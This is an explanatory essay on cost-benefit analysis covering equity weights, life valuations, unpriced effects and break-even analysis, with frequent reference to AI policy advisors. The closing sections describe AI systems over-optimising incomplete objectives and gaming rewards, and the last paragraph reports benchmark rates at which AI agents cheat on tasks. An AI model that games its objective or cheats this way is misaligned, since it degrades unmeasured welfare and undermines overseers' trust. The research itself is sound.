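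If analysts weight every cost and every benefit, changing the reference income multiplies all of them by the same number, so no policy moves from pass to fail. The choice of reference income matters when analysts weight only the costs or only the benefits, or when they compare a weighted total with an unweighted budget.

The elasticity matters in every case, and British guidance has used two values for it. The old 3.5% discount rate assumed an elasticity of 1, while the equity weights use 1.3. Someone with twice the reference income therefore got a weight of 0.41 if they were alive today, but 0.5, before any pure time preference, if they lived in the future and were richer because of growth. An AI policy advisor that copied both numbers would give more weight to rich people in the future than to equally rich people today, though no official ever defended that as a policy.

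### What an unweighted analysis assumes

Leaving out the weights is the same as setting μ to zero, which gives the column of ones in the table. Using an unweighted analysis means assuming either that an extra dollar does the same good for everybody or that the difference should not affect the decision. Febrizio and colleagues note that the 2023 Circular called such estimates "traditionally weighted".

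In an earlier example, a person with an income of $200,000 gains $100 from a policy and a person with an income of $10,000 loses $60. The richer person has 20 times the income, so the poorer person's dollar counts 20^μ times as much. The policy passes only if μ is below about 0.17, which is far lower than any of the official values. If welfare is the logarithm of income, adding up unweighted dollars counts the richer person's welfare 20 times as heavily as the poorer person's.

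The assumption matters most when a policy takes money from poor people. In 2019 the Trump administration proposed to restrict eligibility for food aid. Equitable Growth (2023), a think tank that supported the weights, objected that the impact analysis counted billions of dollars in benefit cuts only as a "transfer" from recipients to the federal government. Without weights, a transfer leaves net benefit unchanged, whoever loses the money. If the recipients had a quarter of the median income and the taxpayers who gained had the median income, the 2023 weights would count each $1 billion cut as a loss of about $7 billion to recipients and a gain of $1 billion to taxpayers.

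Agencies did not have to use these weights. They had to publish unweighted estimates either way, and could treat the weighted estimates as their main result unless these were less informative about welfare. An official who tells an AI system to maximise net benefits without mentioning income has chosen an elasticity of zero.

### The weight hidden in the value of a statistical life

Poorer people will generally pay less for a given cut in their risk of death because they have less money and more urgent uses for it, not because they care less about staying alive. US agencies ignore this difference and apply one value of a statistical life to everyone.

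Farrow (2021), in *When All Lives Matter Equally*, points out that this practice contains equity weights. Suppose people with half the median income would pay $5 million per statistical life and the agency uses $10 million. Each dollar of their own valuation then counts as two. In general, the hidden weight is

hidden weight = (income ÷ reference income)^(−η)

where η is the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life, a number for how fast people's willingness to pay for safety rises with income. If they pay in proportion to income, η is 1. The formula has the same form as the equity weight, with η in place of μ.

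In the drinking-water example, suppose the people protected have half the median income and would pay $5 million per statistical life, while the people who pay the $600 million have the median income. At a 7% discount rate, the choices give these results:

| Value of a statistical life | Equity weight | Present value of benefits | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | none | $248 million | −$352 million |
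| $10 million for everyone | none | $496 million | −$104 million |
| $5 million | 2.4 (μ = 1.25) | $590 million | −$10 million |
| $5 million | 2.5 (μ = 1.3) | $611 million | $11 million |
| $5 million | 2.6 (μ = 1.4) | $655 million | $55 million |

The rule breaks even at an elasticity of about 1.27. It passes with the Green Book's figure and fails with the one Freeman and Groom proposed, although nobody could measure the elasticity precisely enough to tell the two figures apart.

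Applying the 2.5 weight to the uniform $10 million would be a mistake because it would count income twice, once in raising the value from $5 million to $10 million and again in the weight. The resulting benefits would be $1.22 billion. The combined multiplier would be 4.9, which corresponds to an elasticity of 2.3.

The final 2023 Circular avoided this by assuming that η equals μ, at 1.4. People with half the median income would then pay about $3.8 million per statistical life, and a weight of 2.6 brings that back to $10 million, so the uniform value already includes the right weight.

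Kip Viscusi, an economist who reviewed the draft for the White House, thinks the assumption is wrong. In *Peer Review of the Proposed Update of OMB Circular A-4* (Viscusi 2024), he cites several estimates of η near 0.5 or 0.6 and one of 1.4, and says that agencies often use 1. He also argues that using the same value of a statistical life for everyone already favours poor people substantially. With η at 1, the average value is 1.9 times what a worker at the 10th percentile of income would pay and 1.4 times what a worker at the 25th would.

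Viscusi's two points are in tension. If η is 0.6, the 1.9 falls to about 1.5 and the 1.4 to about 1.2, so the uniform value does less for poor people than he suggests. Someone with half the median income would pay about $6.6 million per statistical life, and the Circular's weight would raise that to $17 million. On the evidence he prefers, an agency that accepted an elasticity of 1.4 would therefore have to value reductions in poor people's risks well above the uniform figure.

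#### When the people protected also pay

Sunstein (2023) observes in *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life* that using the same value for everyone works like an equity weight applied only to benefits. Whether it helps poor people depends on who bears the cost.

Suppose the low-income households pay for the water treatment themselves, at $150 each. Even at a 2% discount rate, each household member would be willing to pay only about $112 for the extra safety. An analysis using the uniform $10 million shows a net benefit of $296 million, even though the people counted as winners would rather keep their money. Equity weights cannot correct this because the same people pay and benefit, so the weight multiplies both the $112 and the $150.

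In *Regulation and Redistribution with Lives in the Balance*, the law professor Daniel Hemel calculated who gained from a 2014 US road safety rule that required rear-view cameras in new vehicles. The rule raised car prices and prevented deaths. When Hemel let the value of a statistical life rise with income, at the rate in the Department of Transportation's guidance, lower-income groups lost and higher-income groups gained. When he used one value for everyone, the result reversed. An agency that combined equity weights with the uniform value could therefore adopt a rule because it seemed to help poor people, even though it made them worse off by their own valuation.

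Hemel nevertheless recommends that American agencies keep their present practice of using the same dollar value for every life and not weighting gains and losses by income. He thinks that assigning a lower value to poor people's lives would send a harmful message about their worth, and that agencies lack the information and institutional freedom to apply a full set of weights well. These are reasons to use a known approximation, but they don't make it correct for a rule whose costs fall mainly on poor households.

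An AI advisor would need to identify which of its inputs already contain an equity weight. The Green Book's values for preventing a death or gaining a year of healthy life are averages from representative samples of the population, whereas a value for green space derived from local house prices reflects residents' incomes. A system that multiplied both by the same equity weight would adjust for income twice for health and once for parks, and checking its arithmetic would not reveal the mistake.

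### Leaving redistribution to taxes

The main economic objection to equity weights is that, although a dollar does more good in a poor household, regulation is the wrong way to get it there. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made this case in 1994. An income tax that takes from high earners discourages some of them from working, because they keep less of any extra earnings. A regulation that takes the same amount at each income level discourages work just as much, and it also makes society spend money on something worth less than it costs. A government that wants to redistribute should therefore choose efficient rules and adjust the income tax.

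The households protected by the drinking-water rule value it at $248 million, and it costs other people $600 million. The government could instead tax those people $600 million, lose 58% of it to administration and weaker incentives, and still give the protected households $252 million in cash. Both groups would be at least as well off as under the rule.

This defence depends on someone actually sending the cash. Governments rarely compensate the people who lose from a particular regulation, and an agency that writes water standards cannot raise income tax. If the rule is dropped and no cash is sent, the households it would have protected lose $248 million in benefits. *The value of a statistical life* (2013) calls regulation a "crude and potentially counterproductive redistributive tool", but allows a possible exception where a nation lacks an optimal income tax and wants more redistribution.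 Valuing safety above what the beneficiaries would pay might then be justified, though this is far from certain.

The legal scholar Matthew Adler bases equity weights on a social welfare function. He notes in *Cost Benefit Analysis and Distributional Weights* that optimal tax theory starts from the same kind of function. So an economist who wants all redistribution done through taxes still needs a view on how much a poor person's dollar should count, to work out what the tax rates should be. The dispute is over which part of government should act on that view.

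Hemel (2025), in *Wealth, Schmealth, Welfare, and Schmelfare*, points out that the unweighted test ignores the economic losses that redistribution causes. The test therefore does not simply maximise wealth, although its critics and some of its defenders suppose that it does. If a rule makes rich people richer and the government taxes them to compensate everybody else, some of the gain is lost in the transfer. If a rule helps poor people directly, the government may need less tax to reach the same distribution.

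This suggests a way to limit the weights. If it costs taxpayers $1.50 to give a poor household an extra dollar, then a dollar of benefit to that household from a regulation should get a weight of no more than 1.5. The water rule would then have weighted benefits of $372 million and fail. It would pass only if transferring a dollar through the tax system cost more than $2.42. The cap replaces a judgment about welfare with an estimate of the cost of transferring money through taxes, which economists can at least study. But it makes sense only where the government would actually use the tax system to make the transfer when that is cheaper.

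An AI advisor that assesses one rule at a time cannot calculate whether the losers will be compensated, because that depends on what the legislature does later. It can report how much compensation they would need, whether any existing programme would pay it, and how the recommendation changes if none would. If its designers instead have it assume that taxes will compensate the losers, its advice could leave the same households a little worse off with each of a hundred rules.

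### Who should choose the weights

Viscusi also questioned the authority for the weights. In 2023 he told the White House to remove them because neither economists nor the public agree on them. He thought they expressed the welfare function of President Biden's budget office rather than that of American society. He predicted that no Republican or centrist Democratic administration would keep them.

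He also points out that economists estimate a person's welfare function from choices, which leave its scale undetermined. If one person's welfare function is u and another's is 2u, they will make identical decisions about risk and money. So evidence that an extra dollar adds less to a person's welfare as they get richer does not establish that it adds less to a rich person's welfare than to a different, poorer person's.

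The point is correct, but it applies to unweighted analysis too. The equity-weight formula assumes that people with the same income benefit equally from an extra dollar. If μ is 1.3, measuring welfare by adding up unweighted dollars requires the stranger assumption that people on the median income would get 2.5 times as much welfare from a given income as people on half the median. Since no one can observe the scale, treating people alike is the more natural starting point for a government.

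The charge that weights are political is harder to answer, and perhaps supporters should accept it. A value of 1.4 is partly a judgment about inequality, and voters can reasonably reject either it or zero. Zero has the practical advantage that administrations of both parties used it for decades, which made their analyses comparable.

Viscusi would instead publish the effects on a standard set of income groups and let politicians weigh them. Glenn Blomquist, another reviewer, similarly recommends in *Advice on Guidance Peer Review of Draft Circular A-4 Regulatory Analysis* that the main estimate use conventional market values, with the effects on different groups shown alongside. Viscusi rejects the excuse that the data do not exist. After officials told him and James Hamilton that nobody could analyse the distributional effects of cleaning up toxic waste sites, the two analysed them for more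 than 200 sites, using data on small neighbourhoods.

Publishing the effects by income group is useful whichever side is right, because readers can then apply any elasticity. For the water rule, an AI advisor could report that the people protected have half the median income, that those who pay have the median income, and that the rule passes if the elasticity is above 1.27. Officials would make the judgment themselves. This works less well when a system searches thousands of possible policies and shows officials the best five. The system has to rank the policies to pick those five, and any ranking on a single scale needs weights, so someone with the authority to choose the weights must do so before the search begins.

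### The 1995 dispute over lives in poor countries

Income-based life values caused a diplomatic crisis when economists applied them to the whole world. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had asked a group of economists to estimate the social costs of global warming. According to Down To Earth, David Pearce of University College London was a lead author, and the group also included R. K. Pachauri of India's Tata Energy Research Institute. The group valued a statistical life at up to $1.5 million in the richest countries and as little as $100,000 in poor ones, based on what people in each country were willing and able to pay to avoid risks of death.

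India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, wrote to other governments in the spring of 1995 calling the calculations "absurd and discriminatory". That July in Geneva, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and elsewhere vetoed the summary of the chapter and demanded a common value for all lives, preferably the higher one. *Global row over value of human life*, by the journalist Fred Pearce (1995), reported that the economists refused to change the chapter. David Pearce called it a matter of "scientific correctness versus political correctness". Some people in rich countries objected too. Sir Crispin Tickell, who advised the British prime minister on the environment, called the figures "ludicrous", according to The Independent.

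The two sides disagreed about how much the values mattered. David Pearce maintained that averaging them would barely change the study's conclusions. According to Times Higher Education, the disputed summary claimed that equal values would have reversed them. Both claims could be right, because "equal" can mean several things. Suppose 20 of every 100 people live in rich countries, and 20 of every 100 climate deaths occur there:

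| Value per statistical life | 20 of 100 deaths in rich countries | 5 of 100 deaths in rich countries |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million in rich countries, $100,000 in poor ones | $38 million | $17 million |
| World average, $380,000 | $38 million | $38 million |
| $1.5 million for everyone | $150 million | $150 million |

Averaging the life values doesn't change the total if deaths are distributed in proportion to population. If deaths fall mostly on poor countries, averaging more than doubles the total, and using the higher value for everyone multiplies it almost ninefold. The campaigner Aubrey Meyer, who organised much of the opposition, put the study's damage estimate at 1.5% to 2% of world output and the cost of preventing the damage at more than 2%. Whether different life values would reverse that comparison depends on how far above 2% the cost was and how much of the damage consisted of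 deaths.

David Pearce argued that there was no scientific basis for valuing all lives at the higher level, but equity weights provide an ethical basis. If incomes also differ by a factor of 15, an elasticity of 1 gives a dollar in the poorer country 15 times the weight of a dollar in the richer one, and $100,000 becomes $1.5 million. The governments were in effect asking for that weight. The economists had used a weight of 1 when they added up willingness to pay as if it were welfare, and that choice had no better scientific basis.

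Meyer also found that the life values assumed poor countries would stay poor, while the IPCC's emissions forecasts assumed they would grow richer. Richer people would pay more for safety, so the values should have risen along with the emissions.

Governments approved a summary in Montreal that October. In December, a British minister told Parliament that it already reflected reservations about the differing values (Hansard 1995). According to the IPCC (2007), the panel's next assessment, in 2001, recommended uniform average values to "treat all human beings as equal". In *The Use of Average Damages*, the panel also recognised that a uniform value is a special case of income weighting. Some analyses still use differing values. Viscusi notes that the EPA's 2022 analysis of the damage from carbon emissions used the American value for deaths in the United States and income-adjusted values for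 deaths elsewhere.

An AI system that took its values for human life from published willingness-to-pay studies would reproduce much of the 1995 table, because the estimates in those studies are lower for poorer countries. Without instructions, it might use valuations it picked up in training, which would be harder to spot. Officials can prevent both problems by specifying either a single value or income-based values with weights, and by checking that the system applies them abroad as well as at home.

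### Who is in the sum

Every weight so far applies only to people the analysis includes. Anyone it leaves out gets a weight of zero, however poor they are.

Under the Green Book, analysts count costs and benefits only to UK residents, except in foreign aid, where they also count those in the recipient country. They also exclude some residents' gains. When a fraudster takes public money, the UK government tells analysts to treat the money as though it had left British society. A scheme that costs £4 million and prevents £10 million of fraud therefore shows a net benefit of £6 million. If the fraudster's gain counted like any other transfer, the scheme would show a net loss of £4 million. Most people would agree with this exclusion, but it comes from a moral view about crime, not from the weighting formula.

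Whether to count gains to foreigners is a larger question. Suppose a US rule costs Americans $100 million and prevents $500 million of climate damage, $50 million of it in the United States. The rule has a net cost of $50 million if the agency counts only Americans, and a net benefit of $400 million if it counts everyone. The 2023 Circular allowed agencies to use the global figure as their main result in some cases, generally with a separate estimate for US citizens and residents.

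Viscusi wanted the domestic figure to come first. He argues that Congress often writes statutes to benefit "the Nation" and that American policy should reflect the preferences of American citizens. He still supports reporting global benefits for climate policy. The United States gains if its emissions cuts persuade other countries to cut theirs, and if Americans care about people abroad, that concern is a domestic benefit too. A purely national objective can therefore include many effects abroad, but only as far as they matter to people at home.

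The philosophical case for the global figure is that a person's suffering is just as bad on the other side of a border. Broome used the same idea about place to argue for impartiality over time. A government can reply that it acts for its residents, as a lawyer acts for a client, without believing that other people matter less. That reply is reasonable when the government spends residents' taxes on their schools, but weaker when a policy harms outsiders, because lawyers may not injure third parties to help a client.

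Combining global scope with equity weights greatly changes the results. If the people abroad have a twentieth of the US median income, an elasticity of 1.4 gives each of their dollars a weight of 66, and the $450 million of foreign benefits becomes about $30 billion. Almost any domestic programme would then score worse than sending the money overseas. Some people accept that conclusion, but no government budgets that way, and a system that applied both settings would give advice its officials could not use.

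Both countries already count effects on residents who are not yet born. A Green Book appraisal therefore counts a British child born in 2060 but normally not a child living in Kenya today. Analysts cannot ask future people what they would pay for anything, and the IPCC notes that many studies assume preferences will stay the same.

Policies on housing, health or family benefits can also change how many people there will be. Suppose one option leads to 100 people with a welfare level of 10 each, and another leads to 150 people with a level of 8. A system that maximised total welfare would choose the larger population (1,200 against 1,000), while one that maximised average welfare would choose the smaller. The equity-weight formula does not resolve this choice, because it compares gains to people who exist under either option. An official who tells an AI advisor to maximise "social welfare"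 over several generations would have to specify total or average welfare, or exclude changes in population from the objective and ask for a separate account of them.

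## Theory: effects that have no price

At a 7% discount rate, the drinking-water rule's benefits fall $104 million short of its costs, but those benefits include only the deaths the rule prevents. Cleaner water may also prevent illness, taste better and help wildlife downstream. If the agency names these effects without putting a dollar value on them, they are called unquantified effects and count as zero in the total.

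### Why an effect may lack a price

An effect may have no price because nobody has the data, or because people disagree about what the change is worth even when the data exist. Some goods can't be replaced with money, and some people think it is wrong to put a price on rights or dignity at all. Official guidance only partly separates these problems. Under the Green Book, analysts express an effect in money if they can, in other numbers if they can't, and in words as a last resort. That procedure suits missing data much better than it suits a moral objection to pricing.

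#### Nobody has the data

Suppose animal studies suggest that the contaminant slows children's development, but nobody has studied exposed children. Economists could value the harm if they knew how large it was. Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the agency should present whatever figures it has and describe the likely timing, location and distribution of the effect. It can also ask experts for estimates, or consider waiting for more research. The UK government recommends research, pilot studies and evaluations of earlier policies to fill such gaps.

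Waiting to act until benefits can be measured can do harm. Frank Ackerman, Lisa Heinzerling and Rachel Massey pointed out in *Applying Cost-Benefit to Past Decisions* (2005) that the EPA began restricting lead in petrol in the 1970s, before analysts could have quantified most of the benefits. The agency's well-known analysis showing that the benefits far exceeded the costs came in 1985. Counting unmeasured benefits as zero would have favoured leaving the lead in.

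#### Nobody agrees on the price

Biologists may be able to count the fish in a river even when nobody knows what a fish is worth to the public. In such cases, both countries allow cost-effectiveness analysis, which compares an option's cost with its benefits in physical units. Suppose one design for the treatment plants costs $600 million and protects 30 kilometres of river, while another costs $650 million and protects 50 kilometres. Each extra kilometre then costs $2.5 million. Officials can make that comparison without pricing the river, though they still have to decide whether the extra 20 kilometres are worth $50 million. British analysts typically appraise defence this way, because they cannot easily express peace and security in money.

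Another approach is to score every option on several criteria, multiply the scores by weights and add them up. The Green Book recommends against this simple weighting and scoring because the method lacks an objective basis and can make decisions less transparent. For drawing up the shortlist, it permits a more careful version in which a facilitator helps experts and stakeholders weigh the differences between the options. An AI policy advisor told to "balance" cost, health and nature would probably have to use something like the simple version, with weights that no official had seen.

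#### Money cannot replace it

Suppose one of the treatment plants needs a reservoir, which would flood a valley with a spring unlike any other. The loss would be irreversible, because nobody could undo it, and the spring would be irreplaceable, because nothing else could take its place. A loss can be irreversible even when the thing lost is replaceable. For example, the council can't undo the felling of an ordinary street tree, but it can plant another.

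Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that an irreversible choice has a cost that an ordinary expected-value calculation leaves out. Suppose the reservoir is worth $50 million and the spring is worth either $10 million or $80 million, with equal odds. The spring's expected value is $45 million, so building now has an expected net benefit of $5 million. If five years of research would reveal the spring's value, the government could wait and build only if it is $10 million. Half the time it would gain $40 million, which is worth about $35 million today at a 3% discount rate. Waiting has an expected net benefit of about $17 million, less the cost of the research.

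The 2003 Circular and the Green Book both mention this technique, called real options analysis. The UK government cautions that the probabilities the technique requires can make the result look more accurate than it is. The technique also still treats the spring as equivalent to a sum of money, and someone who considers the spring irreplaceable denies that equivalence.

The usual measure of value, willingness to pay, makes that denial hard to see. People can't pay more to keep the spring than they have, but there is no limit to what they could demand for giving it up. Michael Hanemann showed in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (1991) that the two amounts can differ enormously when a good has few substitutes. For example, a person might pay at most $200 to save the spring but refuse any sum for its destruction, and an analysis based on willingness to pay would record only the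 $200.

#### Pricing it may be wrong

Under the 2003 Circular, analysts should identify important non-monetary values so that policymakers can compare them with the monetary ones. Under the Green Book, legal requirements and ethical standards can also act as constraints, and an option that breaches one should not reach the shortlist.

A constraint suits a right better than a price does, but whoever writes the constraint must specify which acts it forbids or how much risk of a violation is too much. Almost any policy carries some small risk of violating someone's rights. For instance, water inspectors who enter a million homes will eventually enter one unlawfully. A constraint against any such risk would rule out every inspection programme, even a very good one.

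### Break-even analysis

When an effect has no price, an analyst can calculate how large the effect must be for the policy to be worth its cost. US officials call this break-even analysis, and British officials call the result a switching value.

Spread over 30 years at 7%, the $600 million cost of the drinking-water rule is equivalent to $48.4 million a year. The deaths it prevents are worth $40 million a year, which leaves a gap:

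required unpriced benefit = $48.4 million − $40 million = $8.4 million a year

The rule passes if its unpriced benefits, minus any unpriced harms, are worth at least that much. That is about $2.10 a year per person if all 4 million people who drink the water benefit, or about $17 if only 500,000 do, perhaps the children whose development the contaminant might slow. Preventing less than one additional death a year would also be enough.

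At a 3% discount rate, the rule's benefits already exceed its costs by about $9.4 million a year, and the analyst can ask how large an unpriced harm would have to be to reverse the result. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022), a post on an environmental law blog, uses a similar example in which a project has $60 million of benefits and $55 million of quantifiable costs. An unpriced harm of more than $5 million would make that project a bad one.

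The calculation shows how much the missing effects must be worth to justify the rule, but not whether they are real or whether people value them at $17. Two officials who accept the arithmetic can still disagree about the rule, but both will be judging the missing effects against the same $17 figure.

*The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein 2014) recommends break-even analysis when an effect can't be quantified, either because too little is known or because it involves something like dignity or fairness. An earlier paper, *Nonquantifiable* (Sunstein 2013), explains that the method is most useful when an agency can identify upper or lower bounds. Suppose the water rule would prevent between 100 and 300 illnesses a year, and agencies value a similar illness at $100,000. The unpriced benefit is then between $10 million and $30 million, and even the lower bound is high enough to justify the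 rule. If the range were 10 to 300 illnesses, the benefit could be as little as $1 million, and the calculation would not settle whether to adopt the rule.

The EPA faced a similar problem in 2001, when it tightened the limit on arsenic in drinking water. It estimated the costs at about $206 million a year, using a 7% rate, and the benefits it could price at $140 million to $198 million. For the rule to break even, the remaining benefits had to be worth between $8 million and $66 million a year. They included preventing several types of cancer for which the agency had no usable estimates, so it was reasonable, though far from certain, to judge that they were large enough.

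Break-even analysis can help with dignity too. In 2010 the US Department of Justice issued accessibility rules that required more space in some toilet rooms. The extra space cost more than the benefits the department could price. It calculated that the requirement would be worthwhile if the disabled people who benefited valued the gain in dignity and independence at just under 5 cents a visit. Few people would say it was worth less. The department only had to judge whether the gain was worth at least that much, without deciding what dignity is worth in general.

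Such small figures are persuasive partly because of their units. The water rule's shortfall is $104 million in total, $8.4 million a year, or $2.10 a year per person, which is less than a cent a day. An AI advisor that was biased toward a particular answer, or had learned which answers officials accept, could choose the unit that made the shortfall look large or small. Officials can prevent this by fixing the format in advance and requiring both the total and the amount per person affected.

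Effects without useful bounds are harder to handle. According to *Uneasy Case for Breakeven Analysis* (2014), a reply in the same law review, Sunstein suggests using other regulatory benefits, such as the value of a statistical life, as benchmarks. Such a benchmark works for a serious illness, which people can compare with a risk of death. It helps much less with the spring, because there is no accepted way to decide how many springs are worth one prevented death.

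### Should analysts quantify everything?

The legal scholar Laurence Tribe gave an early warning about mixing numbers with unmeasured considerations in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971). He was responding to two scholars who had proposed that jurors in criminal trials use probability theory to assess evidence. In their example, a palm print on a murder weapon matches the defendant's and would match one person in a thousand. If the other evidence suggests a 25% chance of guilt, the match raises it to 99.7%. The calculation makes it easy to forget that someone might have planted the weapon, because nobody knows how likely that is.

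Tribe called this the "dwarfing of soft variables" and summed up the attitude behind it as "If you can't count it, it doesn't exist." His argument applies readily to policy, where a minister who reads "−$104 million", followed by two paragraphs about children and rivers, may remember only the number. Tribe's account of how people think is plausible, but he offered no experiments to show how often this happens. His worry is also compatible with using numbers more widely, because if measured effects crowd out unmeasured ones, one response is to measure more of them.

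Ackerman, an economist, and Heinzerling, a law professor, rejected that response in *Priceless* (2004). They argued that calling life or nature priceless means that a price is the wrong way to express its value, not that its price is infinite. Nobody can buy the right to kill a stranger for $10 million, even though an agency may use that figure to value a statistical life. They also thought that pricing hides moral choices inside technical ones, where the public cannot easily find them. They wanted officials to consider costs and benefits together without converting everything into money, and to give more weight to precaution and fairness.

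Their argument is strongest when a policy deliberately harms identifiable people, since compensation does not normally make that acceptable. It is weaker when the government must choose between ways of protecting people. The water rule prevents 120 deaths over 30 years for $600 million, or $5 million each. If another programme could prevent 600 deaths with the same money, funding the water rule because the government refused to compare the two would result in 480 more deaths. The government can compare deaths with deaths without giving them a money value, but deciding how much to spend on both programmes instead of on schools requires some kind of exchange rate, even if no one writes it down.

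By contrast, the law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner argued in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* (2016) that regulators should still quantify uncertain effects, using their best estimates. An official who approves the water rule at a 7% discount rate has already assumed that the unpriced benefits exceed $8.4 million a year. If the official writes the estimate down, others can criticise it and the agency can revise it as evidence arrives.

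Suppose the official thinks there is a 50% chance that the benefits are worth $2 million a year, a 30% chance of $10 million and a 20% chance of $30 million. The expected value is $10 million, so the rule passes. If a colleague moves 10 percentage points from the highest figure to the lowest, the expected value falls to $7.2 million and the rule fails. Masur and Posner's point is that the numbers make it clear what the two disagree about. But the result can depend on a difference that neither person could defend with evidence.

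*The Problem of Unquantified Benefits* (Sinden, 2019) examines how often and to what extent benefits go unquantified in practice. The gaps in the EPA analyses it covers were not random. Particulate matter played an outsized role in the analyses and toxic substances an undersized one, and ecological effects were among the missing benefits. An adviser that maximised priced benefits would therefore tend to favour rules on well-studied pollutants, whether or not these did the most harm. Filling every gap with a guess would reduce that bias but make it harder for readers to tell which parts of the total rested on evidence.

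*The Problem of Unquantified Benefits* also distinguishes using cost-benefit analysis as a "litmus test" from using it to set a standard. The distinction shows a limitation of break-even analysis. Suppose a stricter limit on the contaminant would cost $900 million and prevent five deaths a year. At a 7% discount rate, it would need $22.5 million a year in unpriced benefits to be better than no rule.

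| | Original limit | Stricter limit |
|---|---|---|
| Unpriced benefit needed, per year | $8.4 million | $22.5 million |
| Actual unpriced benefit, if known | $20 million | $25 million |
| True net benefit, per year | $11.6 million | $2.5 million |

Both limits pass the break-even test, but the original one is much better. To choose between them, officials need to know whether the stricter limit brings at least $14 million a year in additional unpriced benefits, and here it brings only $5 million. The same problem arises with every further option, so an advisor that searches thousands of policies cannot rely on one break-even figure for each.

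Masur and Posner are right that a stated guess is better than an unstated one when the effect is a matter of fact, such as the number of illnesses. A guess at the price of a right is different, because evidence will never correct it. But leaving a number out can be as political as putting one in, as when the EPA decided in 2026 to stop pricing some benefits of cleaner air.

### Maximising an incomplete objective

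As Robinson notes, both the 2003 and 2023 versions of Circular A-4 warn that "you cannot conduct a good regulatory analysis according to a formula". A human analyst can notice when the formula has left something out, but an AI system that maximises the formula may make the omission much worse.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model mathematically how this happens in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about several features of the world, called attributes. More of each is better, but resources are limited, so no one can have unlimited amounts of them all. A designer gives an AI system an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the system keeps changing the world to raise its score as far as resources allow.

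In a simple version, a government divides $100 million between reducing a measured contaminant in a river and everything else people want from the river. Suppose public welfare is the sum of the logarithms of the two amounts, in millions of dollars, so each extra dollar spent on either does less good than the one before. The AI system's objective counts only the contaminant spending.

| Spending on the contaminant | Spending on everything else | Public welfare |
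|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $80 million | 7.38 |
| $50 million | $50 million | 7.82 |
| $80 million | $20 million | 7.38 |
| $95 million | $5 million | 6.16 |
| $99 million | $1 million | 4.60 |
| $99.99 million | $10,000 | 0.00 |

The system's score rises in every row. Public welfare improves at first, because the government was spending too little on the contaminant. An official who checked the system after the first $30 million of changes would therefore have good reason to trust it. Welfare then falls back to its starting point and keeps falling, and it falls without limit as the unmeasured part of the budget approaches zero.

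Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove this in two steps. They first show that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum. Otherwise the system could reduce that attribute further, use the freed resources to increase one it counts, and raise its score. This alone need not be disastrous, since the minimum might be tolerable.

The second step gives the conditions under which it is disastrous. Pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or worse for people, as typically happens when each attribute has diminishing returns. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. Then welfare eventually falls below any given level. This happens whichever attributes the objective includes, and however many, as long as one that can fall far enough is missing.

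#### What the model assumes

The system never stops optimising and never receives a new objective. A government that adopts a policy once and reviews it after five years applies much less optimisation pressure.

The model also assumes that attributes compete for resources. In practice, one change often improves several attributes at once. A filter that removes the contaminant may also remove a bad taste, so an advisor that ignored taste could still improve it. This protection usually weakens as the advisor runs out of options that improve everything and turns to ones that sacrifice one attribute for another.

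Finally, the objective gives the omitted attributes no weight. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that including an attribute with the wrong weight can cause a different failure. In its main example, an agent earns a large reward, M, for reaching its final goal, but then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. A slightly faulty objective also rewards an intermediate state, where the agent can stay and earn an average of M/20 per time step. If each attempt at the final goal took 1,000 time steps, pursuing it would earn only M/1,000 per time step, and the agent would do better by staying in the intermediate state forever. Similarly, an objective that gave a water agency some credit every year for its monitoring network could favour maintaining the network over using it to clean up a river.

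#### Remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first consider requiring the system to leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any rise in the score is a real improvement. In the budget example, though, "everything else" would have to keep its $80 million, so the system could not make even the useful change to an equal split. The system would also have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed.

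They then let a person replace the objective at regular intervals or switch the system off. Replacing the objective does not help against a system that might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in its score, so in that worst case the safest choice is to switch it off at once. But if everything the system takes from omitted attributes goes into the ones it counts, people can benefit by including the attributes that currently do the most good per unit of resources and updating the list before those attributes lose their lead.

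People therefore need to check more often when the system changes things faster. An official who reviewed the river budget after every $10 million moved would stop the system at the equal split. One who waited until $70 million had moved would find $90 million going to the contaminant and welfare at 6.80, lower than before the system started.

Combining both remedies at every step eventually leads to the best possible state. Each time, the person chooses two attributes for the objective, the one where a little more would be worth the most and the one where it would be worth the least, and the system leaves all the others unchanged. But the person must be able to recognise every attribute that matters and judge what a little more of it would be worth. If nobody knows that the contaminant slows children's development, people won't add that effect to the objective, however often they review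 it.

### Contracts and unwritten duties

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, compares faulty AI objectives with incomplete contracts. Economists have long recognised that a contract cannot specify what should happen in every situation, because the parties make mistakes, cannot foresee everything, and may be unable to prove in court that someone did a job badly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell list similar causes of incomplete AI objectives, such as designer error, values that are hard to measure, and the cost of engineering.

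Incomplete contracts still work reasonably well between people, because law and social norms fill many of the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a worker hired to carry boxes across a room. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks round it, although the contract does not mention vases. A robot rewarded only for delivering boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. They concluded that designers cannot solve the problem just by writing better rewards, and that AI systems will need a way to take account of the norms people use to interpret instructions.

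Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) that paying workers for measurable results draws effort away from work their employer can't measure. If teachers earn a bonus for test results, they may neglect curiosity, so a fixed salary that rewards no particular task can work better. The equivalent for an AI policy advisor would be to let it calculate net benefits and compare options without training it to maximize them.

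Today's language models were trained on a great deal of text about norms and could explain why nobody should knock over the vase, but they may not act on that knowledge when a shortcut would complete the task. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

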